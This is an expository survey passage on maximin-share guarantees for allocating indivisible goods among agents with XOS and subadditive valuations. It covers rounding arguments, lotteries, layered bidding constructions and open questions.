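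The rounding follows a 1993 method by Shmoys and Tardos. It lists the fractions that an agent holds, from her most valuable good to her least valuable, and cuts the list into slots that each contain one unit in total. Hall's theorem shows that every full slot can receive a different whole good from among those in it. For example, an agent with half of each of four goods worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a fractional value of 5. Her first slot contains the halves of the two best goods and her second the other two, so after rounding she has at least 3 + 1 = 4. In general, the good an agent gets from one slot is worth at least as much as the whole of the next slot, so she loses at most the value of the first slot, which is no more than that of her best good.

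When the target is only 5/16 of her maximin share, an agent who loses one good can lose most of the value she needs, so Li and Sun let agents reserve some goods whole. The proof has four steps.

After scaling each agent's maximin share (MMS) to 1, the arbitrator gives away single goods, and then pairs, that are worth at least 5/16 to someone. Each remaining agent assigns a credit of 1 to every intact bundle in her MMS partition, 1/2 to a bundle that has lost one good to a pair, and 0 to the rest. A pair removes at most one unit of credit, so if r agents remain, each has a total credit of at least r.

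An option consists of a set of reserved goods, auxiliary additive values for other goods in the same bundle, and a threshold. The auxiliary values come from the bundle's supporting function, usually by capping the largest values and then rescaling all the values to a fixed total. The threshold allows for the good lost in rounding. If the auxiliary value of an agent's fractions exceeds the threshold, her reserved goods and rounded goods are together worth at least 5/16 under her true valuation. Each reserved good lowers the total auxiliary value by 1/3, so an agent who reserves nothing has a total of 1 and an agent who reserves one good has 2/3. An agent may also reserve three goods that reach the target by themselves, which leaves her no auxiliary value.

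**Dividing the other goods.** An agent's fraction of a good is the probability that she would get the largest product if every agent drew a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and multiplied it by her auxiliary value for the good. If two agents have auxiliary values of 2 and 1, their fractions are 2/3 and 1/3.

Li and Sun score every combination of options by adding up the expected largest product for each unreserved good and subtracting all the thresholds. Among the combinations in which no two agents reserve the same good, they choose one with the highest score.

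The exponential distribution is memoryless, so when an agent's product is the largest, it exceeds the next largest by her auxiliary value on average. Including her therefore raises the expected largest product by her auxiliary value times her fraction. In the example, the expected largest product is 1 with the second agent alone and 7/3 with both, and the difference of 4/3 is 2 times 2/3. Over all the goods, these increases add up to the auxiliary value of her fractions. If dropping her option would lower the score, that value must exceed her threshold, and she reaches her target after rounding.

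It remains to show that each agent has an option that raises the score, whatever the others choose. The other r − 1 agents each claim at most one unit, counting their auxiliary values and 1/3 for each reserved good. The agent's own bundles are disjoint and have a total credit of at least r, so at least one has more credit than the others claim from it. Li and Sun prove that such a bundle always contains a suitable option.

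The number 5/16 comes from the case where the bundle has lost one good to a pair and another agent has reserved a second good. The others' auxiliary claims on the rest are then below 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With a target of α, the lost good was worth less than α. The reserved good and the best remaining good are also worth less than α together, since otherwise the arbitrator would have given them away as a pair. Without these three goods, the bundle is still worth more than 1 − 2α. Li and Sun show that if a bundle is worth A without its best good and the others claim L from it, the agent can secure any target below (1 − L)A. Here L is below 1/6 and A is above 1 − 2α, so the agent can secure α if α ≤ (5/6)(1 − 2α), which holds up to α = 5/16.

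If the bundle has lost one good to a pair and nobody has reserved another, Li and Sun sometimes have to compare three options: reserving nothing, the best good or the second-best good. They prove that the weighted average of the three changes in the score, with weights in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, is positive. At least one option therefore increases the score, but they do not identify which one.

Li and Sun developed the algorithms and proofs in extensive exchanges with AI models, especially GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Their algorithm searches all combinations of options, so it is not fast. Akrami and colleagues cite 1/8 as the best fraction known in 2023 for a polynomial-time algorithm. That algorithm, from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, uses demand queries and queries that return a bundle's supporting function.

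### When each good adds 0 or 1

The guarantee rises to 1/2 if every good adds either 0 or 1 to the value of any bundle, because bundles can then be cut without wasting value. Suppose an agent has a bundle worth k and discards goods one at a time until no more can be removed without lowering its value. Removing any remaining good would then lower the value by 1. Under an XOS valuation these losses add up to at most k, so at most k goods remain. Since each good adds at most 1, exactly k remain. Each has a supporting value of 1, so any j of them are worth j, and the agent can split the bundle into parts worth j and k − j for any whole number j up to k.

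Kulkarni and colleagues proved that an agent with a binary XOS valuation has an AnyPrice share of at most twice her maximin share plus 1. They also showed how to guarantee each agent about 0.122 of her AnyPrice share. *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (2026) raises this guarantee to 1/2 with a polynomial-time algorithm, even for unequal entitlements. With equal entitlements, every agent therefore gets at least half of her maximin share. No larger fraction can be guaranteed, because the valuations in the XOS square are binary XOS.

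### Between 5/16 and 1/2

For general XOS valuations, the largest fraction of the maximin share that can be guaranteed for every number of agents lies between 5/16 and 1/2. Groups of up to four can always reach 1/2, by Christodoulou and colleagues' theorem for subadditive agents. No more than 1/2 can be guaranteed for groups of any size. For example, suppose n − 1 agents want the pairs from one pairing of 2n goods, and the last agent wants the pairs from another pairing that shares no pair with the first. If the first n − 1 agents each get a pair they want, the two remaining goods are not a pair the last agent wants, so some agent must go without a wanted pair and gets at most half of its maximin share.

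Li and Sun leave the gap open. They also ask whether reserving goods can improve the guarantees for the AnyPrice share, since their 5/16 guarantee applies only to the maximin share.

### Higher promises on average

A lottery over allocations can guarantee each agent a higher average value than any single allocation can. In the XOS square, each agent has a share of 2, but the two agents' values add up to at most 3 in every allocation. The most a lottery can give both agents is an average of 1.5, or 3/4 of their shares.

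Feige and Grinberg showed that the exact limit for XOS agents in general is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The proof is short when agents have equal entitlements. Each agent independently picks one of the n bundles in her MMS partition at random, and each good goes to a random agent among those whose chosen bundle contains it. Each agent's chosen bundle contains a given good with probability 1/n, so somebody gets the good with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. By symmetry, an agent keeps each good in her chosen bundle with this probability, which is always more than 1 − 1/e. The bundle's supporting function is additive, so on average she keeps at least that fraction of the bundle's value.

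A larger version of the square shows that no lottery can do better. It has nⁿ goods, one for each list of n numbers from 1 to n. Agent i sorts the goods into n bundles by the i-th number and values a set at the largest number of goods it contains from any one of these bundles. In any allocation, each agent's value comes from just one of her bundles. One bundle per agent covers a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the goods, so the agents' average value is at most that fraction of the maximin share. With two agents, this example is the square and the fraction is 3/4. With three agents, there are 27 goods and the fraction is 19/27.

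The lottery with random picks can leave an unlucky agent with nothing. Akrami and colleagues guarantee each agent 1/4 of her maximin share on average and at least 1/8 in every outcome. They first give single goods to agents who value them at 1/4 of their share or more. For the remaining agents, they maximize the sum of values, with each agent's value capped at 1/2 of her share, over allocations that may split goods into halves. This gives everyone at least 1/4. To turn the halves into whole goods, each agent ranks the goods she half owns by value and pairs neighbours. In each of two equally likely outcomes, she gets one good from every pair. She loses at most half the value of her best shared good, which is less than 1/8 of her share.

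In *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations*, Feige (2026) measures the average against a more demanding benchmark, the maximum expectation share. An agent again divides the goods into n bundles but receives one at random, so the agent chooses the division with the highest average bundle value. With two agents and one good worth 6, this share is 3, while the maximin share is 0.

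| Lottery | On average | In every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Akrami and colleagues | 1/4 of the maximin share | 1/8 of the maximin share |
| Feige and Grinberg | 1 − 1/e of the maximum expectation share | no guarantee |
| Feige | 4/27 of the maximum expectation share | 4/17 of the maximin share |

Feige's lottery calls the agents in random order. If an agent's favorite remaining good is worth more than both of her guarantees, she takes it and leaves. An existing algorithm then divides the remaining goods among the remaining agents. Each departure is a valid reduction, so the algorithm's guarantee holds in every outcome, and the random order gives everyone a chance at the few very valuable goods.

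The method works with any algorithm that guarantees each agent a fraction ρ of her maximin share. It also gives each agent, on average, at least ρ/(2 + ρ) of her maximum expectation share, up to a limit of 1/4. With Li and Sun's algorithm, every agent gets at least 5/16 of her maximin share in every outcome and, on average, at least 5/37 (about 0.135) of her maximum expectation share.

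## Is there a constant guarantee for all subadditive valuations?

Any number of agents can each be guaranteed 7/9 of their maximin share if their valuations are additive, 10/27 if they are submodular and 5/16 if they are XOS. Nobody knows whether any positive constant fraction can be guaranteed for all subadditive valuations. Such a fraction could be at most 1/2, because of the example with two agents, where one wants the rows of a square and the other wants the columns. With strong complements, no positive fraction can be guaranteed.

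The best general guarantee shrinks very slowly as the group grows. For example, in a group of 65,536 agents, everyone can get 1/30 of her share. Li and Sun proved this guarantee in November 2026, in the same AI-assisted paper as the 5/16 guarantee.

### What goes wrong without supporting functions

An XOS agent who keeps each good with probability at least p keeps at least a fraction p of the value on average, because of her supporting function. MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* that such guarantees for each good separately are not enough for subadditive valuations.

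For example, take seven goods, numbered 1 to 7, and the sets 4567, 2367, 2345, 1357, 1346, 1256 and 1247. An agent values a bundle at the smallest number of these sets needed to cover it. This valuation is subadditive, because the sets that cover two bundles separately also cover their union. Any two of the sets together miss exactly one good, but some three of them cover everything, so all seven goods together are worth 3.

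Suppose the agent receives one of the seven sets at random. Each good is in four of them, so she gets it with probability 4/7, but her bundle is always worth 1, a third of the total. In larger versions with 2ᵏ − 1 goods, she still gets each good with probability above 1/2, but her bundle is worth only 1/k of the total.

MacRury and colleagues note that every subadditive valuation is within a factor of order log m of some XOS valuation, where m is the number of goods. Applying an XOS algorithm to these approximations guarantees each agent a fraction of order 1/log m of her maximin share. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* gave the first general guarantee for subadditive valuations, which was also of this order.

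Later guarantees depend on the number of agents n instead. Masoud and Saeed Seddighin proved a guarantee of 1/(c log n log log n), where c is a constant above 1,000. *Concentration and maximin fair allocations for subadditive valuations* (Feige and Huang, 2025) improved this to 1/(14 log n). *Beating the Logarithmic Barrier for the Subadditive Maximin Share Problem* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2025) improved it to order 1/(log log n)². *From multi-allocations to allocations, with subadditive valuations* (Feige, 2025) raised that to order 1/log log n.

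Li and Sun's guarantee is of order 1/log* n. The iterated logarithm, log* n, is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to get a result of at most 1. Starting from 65,536, the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* 65,536 is 4.

### Half a share on average

Subadditivity is enough to give every agent half her share on average. MacRury and colleagues describe the main idea, called mirroring, for buyers competing for goods. Suppose each agent picks one of her MMS bundles at random and bids on its goods, and each good goes to the highest bidder. One agent knows how her rivals choose their random bids, but not the bids themselves. She draws imaginary rival bids in the same way, then bids slightly more than the highest imaginary bid on each good in her bundle.

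She wins every good for which the imaginary bid is at least as high as the real one. The goods for which the real bid is at least as high form another random set with the same distribution. The two sets together cover her bundle, so their values add up to at least the bundle's value. Each set is therefore worth at least half the bundle's value on average.

A fixed-point argument shows that all the agents can bid this way at the same time. No lottery can guarantee more than 1/2 in general, since Feige lists that as the exact limit for subadditive agents even when the benchmark is the maximum expectation share. But every outcome of a lottery that is fair on average can still leave some agents with very little.

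### Layers of overlapping bundles

The recent proofs construct one allocation that serves everyone, starting from bundles that may overlap. Every share is scaled to 1, and any single good that meets some agent's final target is given to that agent, which is a valid reduction. The arbitrator then allocates the goods among the remaining agents so that many of them get bundles worth at least 1/2. These agents record their bundles and leave, but the goods become available again. The arbitrator allocates all the goods again among the agents who remain, and repeats this until none are left.

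Each of these rounds is a layer. No layer uses up any goods, so a waiting agent always has all n bundles of her MMS partition available. Bundles in the same layer do not overlap, so each good is in at most as many recorded bundles as there are layers.

If each layer serves a constant fraction of the waiting agents, the process takes about log n layers. Seddighin and Seddighin proved that a layer can serve a larger fraction when fewer agents are waiting. If u of the n agents are waiting and k is n/u rounded down, one layer can serve at least a fraction k/(k + 1) of them. The first layer leaves at most 1/2 of the original group, the second 1/6, the third 1/42 and the fourth 1/1806. The denominator roughly squares each time, so about log log n layers are enough.

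An arbitrator who could buy extra copies of the goods could stop here and hand out the recorded bundles. *Exact Maximin Share Fairness via Adjusted Supply* (2025) proves that agents with additive valuations can all get their full shares if the arbitrator may give each good to up to two agents.

### Repeated random bids

Li and Sun use a form of mirroring to reduce the number of waiting agents faster. Each waiting agent has a budget of 1 in play money and splits it equally among ℓ trials. In each trial, she picks one of her n MMS bundles at random and bids on its goods. Her final bid on a good is the sum of her trial bids on it, and the good goes to the highest bidder.

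If the highest rival bids on the chosen bundle add up to at most half the trial's budget, the agent can win goods worth at least half the bundle with probability at least 1/2, without knowing those bids. The argument uses two imaginary bidders who value the bundle as she does, each with half the trial's budget. If ties count as wins for both, they win every good in the bundle between them, so at least one of them wins goods worth at least half the bundle.

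If both bidders draw their bids from the same distribution, each therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single distribution from which a bidder can draw bids and succeed with at least this probability against any rival bids. The agent spreads the other half of the trial's budget evenly over the goods, which turns ties into wins and makes up for limiting the imaginary bidders to a finite grid of bids.

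With u agents waiting, an agent's rivals bid at most u − 1 in total. They can therefore bid more than 1/(2ℓ), which is half a trial's budget, on at most 2ℓ(u − 1) of her n bundles. If ℓ is n/(4(u − 1)), rounded down, they bid no more than that on at least half of her bundles. Each trial then succeeds with probability at least 1/4. One success is enough, because the other trials can only raise her bids.

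For each agent, all ℓ trials fail with probability at most (3/4)^ℓ, so on average at most u · (3/4)^ℓ agents have no successful trial. At least one outcome does no worse than this average, and the arbitrator uses it as the next layer. The next table shows the process for 65,536 agents, using Seddighin and Seddighin's result for the first three layers.

| Layer | Agents waiting, at most | Method | Agents left, at most |
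|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | Seddighin and Seddighin | 32,768 |
| 2 | 32,768 | Seddighin and Seddighin | 10,922 |
| 3 | 10,922 | Seddighin and Seddighin | 1,560 |
| 4 | 1,560 | 10 trials each | 87 |
| 5 | 87 | 190 trials each | 0 |

As the waiting group shrinks, each agent can have more trials, and the chance that they all fail falls exponentially. Li and Sun prove that at most 1 + log* n layers are needed. Their proof shows that the layers exist but does not give a fast way to find them. Even for a single bundle of 20 goods, each imaginary bidder has more than 137 billion possible bids.

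### Making the bundles disjoint

The arbitrator must still decide who keeps each good that appears in several recorded bundles, and could choose at random among the agents who recorded it. Seddighin and Seddighin show that this works for an agent whose bundle's value is spread over many goods, because she is very likely to keep close to her proportional part of it. But an agent whose value comes from a few goods could lose all of them.

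For such an agent, Seddighin and Seddighin replace the valuation of those few goods with an additive one that never exceeds it. There are only about log n of these goods for each layer, so this step loses a factor of about log log n instead of log m. They then use Hall's theorem to assign whole goods, much as in the rounding for XOS agents, and coin tosses to settle conflicts between the two kinds of agent. Overall, the value falls by a factor equal to the number of layers times about log log n.

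Feige's theorem removes the further factor. In the version that Li and Sun use, d is a power of two and no good is in more than d of the bundles B₁, …, Bₙ. Each agent i can then keep a part of Bᵢ worth at least

vᵢ(Bᵢ)/d − (d − 1) · δᵢ/d,

with no overlaps left, where δᵢ is her value for the best single good in Bᵢ.

Let α be the final target. The arbitrator has already given away the more valuable goods, so each remaining good is worth less than α to every remaining agent. A bundle worth at least 1/2 therefore leaves its owner with at least α if 1/(2d) − (d − 1)α/d = α, which gives α = 1/(4d − 2). Li and Sun take d to be the smallest power of two that is at least 1 + log* n.

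| Agents | log* n | d | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/14 |
| 5 to 16 | 3 | 4 | 1/14 |
| 17 to 65,536 | 4 | 8 | 1/30 |
| 65,537 to 2^65,536 | 5 | 8 | 1/30 |

With 65,536 agents, 1 + log* n is 5, so d is 8 and the guarantee is 1/30. The earlier bound of 1/(14 log n) gives 1/224 with base-2 logarithms. The guarantee stays at 1/30 until n exceeds a tower of seven 2s. A tower of five 2s is 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits.

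For any group of realistic size, the bidding does not improve the guarantee that Seddighin and Seddighin's layers and Feige's theorem give together. The layers alone handle up to 1,805 agents in four rounds, for a guarantee of 1/14, and up to about 10⁵² agents in eight rounds, for a guarantee of 1/30. The bidding matters for the theoretical question because it brings the guarantee much closer to a constant as n grows without limit.

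Feige and Grinberg proved that a subadditive agent's AnyPrice share is at most five times her maximin share. Guaranteeing her some fraction of her maximin share therefore also guarantees her at least a fifth of that fraction of her AnyPrice share.

### One half for few agents or two types

Up to four agents with subadditive valuations can always each get at least half their maximin share, and no larger fraction can be guaranteed. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this by repeatedly cutting the goods into two sides. A cut splits each of an agent's MMS bundles in two, and by subadditivity at least one of the two parts is worth at least half her share to her. So at least one side contains such parts from at least half of her bundles.

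Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. A has three MMS bundles. B and C each merge two of their three, leaving each with two bundles worth at least 1. The proof first divides the goods into B's two bundles, B₁ and B₂. One of them, say B₂, contains parts of two of A's bundles, and each part is worth at least 1/2 to A.

C's two bundles, C₁ and C₂, then split B₁ into two parts. At least one part is worth 1/2 or more to B, say the part inside C₁, and B takes it. The remaining goods include all of C₂ and both of A's parts. A divides these goods into two bundles with one of her parts in each, and C takes the bundle she prefers. Together the two bundles are worth at least 1 to C, so she gets at least 1/2.

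With a fourth agent, D, the proof keeps one of D's MMS bundles untouched and gives A and B parts worth at least 1/2 to them. If C can still form two bundles worth at least 1/2 to her from the other goods, she and D finish by cut-and-choose. If not, at least three of C's MMS bundles have parts worth 1/2 or more to her among the goods that A and B hold. C takes one of these parts, B switches to a part of another of her own bundles, and the proof repeats the check for A and, if that fails, for B. If all three checks fail, A, B and C can each take one of the parts found in these steps without overlap, and D takes her untouched bundle.

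The same kind of cut works for any number of agents if they have only two different valuations. The arbitrator takes an MMS partition for the less common valuation and divides its bundles as evenly as possible between the two sides. One side then contains parts worth at least 1/2 from at least half of the MMS bundles of the more common type. She gives as many of these parts as she can to agents of that type. The bundles on the other side are still whole, and there are enough of them for everyone who remains, so nobody's share has fallen and she can repeat the step.

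Giving one agent more than half of her maximin share is harder. Cut-and-choose does this for two agents, but Christodoulou and colleagues give an example with three agents and 27 goods in which no allocation gives one agent her full share and the other two half of theirs. It is possible to give the first agent her 1-out-of-4 share instead, with the other two still getting half of theirs.

*Exact and approximate maximin share allocations in multi-graphs* (2025) shows that 1/2 is also the largest fraction of the maximin share that can be guaranteed to any number of subadditive agents if each good matters to at most two of them. For groups of up to four agents, Feige's lottery gives each agent at least half her maximin share in every outcome. On average, it also gives her at least 1/4 of her maximum expectation share in groups of two or three, or 4/17 in groups of four.

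The result for four agents also improves the guarantee for groups of five to eight. The arbitrator splits the agents into two teams of at most four and, for each team separately, divides all the goods among its members so that everyone has a bundle worth at least half her share. No good is in more than two bundles, so Feige's theorem with d = 2 gives everyone 1/6 of her share.

### Between subadditive and XOS

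Li and Sun also ask how much of the XOS structure is needed for a constant guarantee. They use q-partitioning valuations, which Bangachev and Weinberg introduced in 2025. A valuation is q-partitioning if, for every bundle and every way of dividing its goods into at most q groups, each group can be given a price so that the prices add up to the bundle's value and the total price of any collection of groups is at most that collection's value. The prices may change with the bundle and the grouping.

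When q = 2, the q-partitioning valuations are exactly the subadditive valuations. When q = m, every good can form its own group, and they are the XOS valuations. For example, suppose ten goods are worth W together, and any smaller non-empty bundle is worth 1. If the agent sorts the goods into t groups, the groups' prices must add up to W, and any t − 1 groups must together cost at most 1. This is possible only if W is at most t/(t − 1). For W of at least 1, the valuation is therefore subadditive up to W = 2, 3-partitioning up to 3/2, 4-partitioning up to 4/3, and XOS up to 10/9.

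Losing one group reduces an agent's value by at most the group's price. So if up to q disjoint pieces are each removed separately from the full bundle, the losses add up to at most the bundle's value. XOS proofs that move pieces between agents rely on this limit, which still holds for comparisons of at most q pieces.

Suppose q is at least n, and cap every agent's value at 1. Take an agent whose bundle is worth z, and consider n separate moves, each giving her one of her n MMS bundles. Her gains across these moves total n(1 − z), while the other n − 1 agents' losses total at most n − 1. This guarantees an improvement only when z is below 1/n.

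Li and Sun therefore divide the agents into two teams of nearly equal size and allocate all the goods to each team separately. Each agent has fewer than n/2 teammates, who together lose less than n/2. If her bundle is worth less than 1/2, her gains add up to more than n/2, so some move improves the total. Everyone eventually reaches 1/2, from which Feige's theorem again gives 1/6.

If q is at least 2n, every MMS bundle can be cut into two pieces, and the guarantee rises to 1/4. The proof replaces capped values with a score for each agent, which depends on the value of her bundle and increases linearly between the points in this table.

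| Value of bundle | 1/4 or less | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

An agent below the target of 1/4 has a score of 0. She cuts each MMS bundle in two by adding goods to the first piece until it is worth at least 3/8. Every good is worth less than 1/4, so the first piece is worth less than 5/8, and the scores of the two pieces add up to at least 1. Her possible gains from all 2n pieces therefore add up to at least n. Li and Sun prove that each of the other n − 1 agents would lose at most 1 in total, so moving some piece to her raises the total score. The total cannot rise forever, so eventually everyone reaches 1/4.

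Both guarantees cover valuations that are not XOS whenever there are more than q goods. A smaller q requires more teams. If q = cn, with c at most 1, everyone can get c/(11 − 5c) of her share, which is 1/17 when q is half of n. At q = 2, this falls to about 2/(11n), so for large groups the general guarantee of order 1/log* n is much better. Li and Sun leave open whether a constant guarantee is possible for any q that grows more slowly than n.
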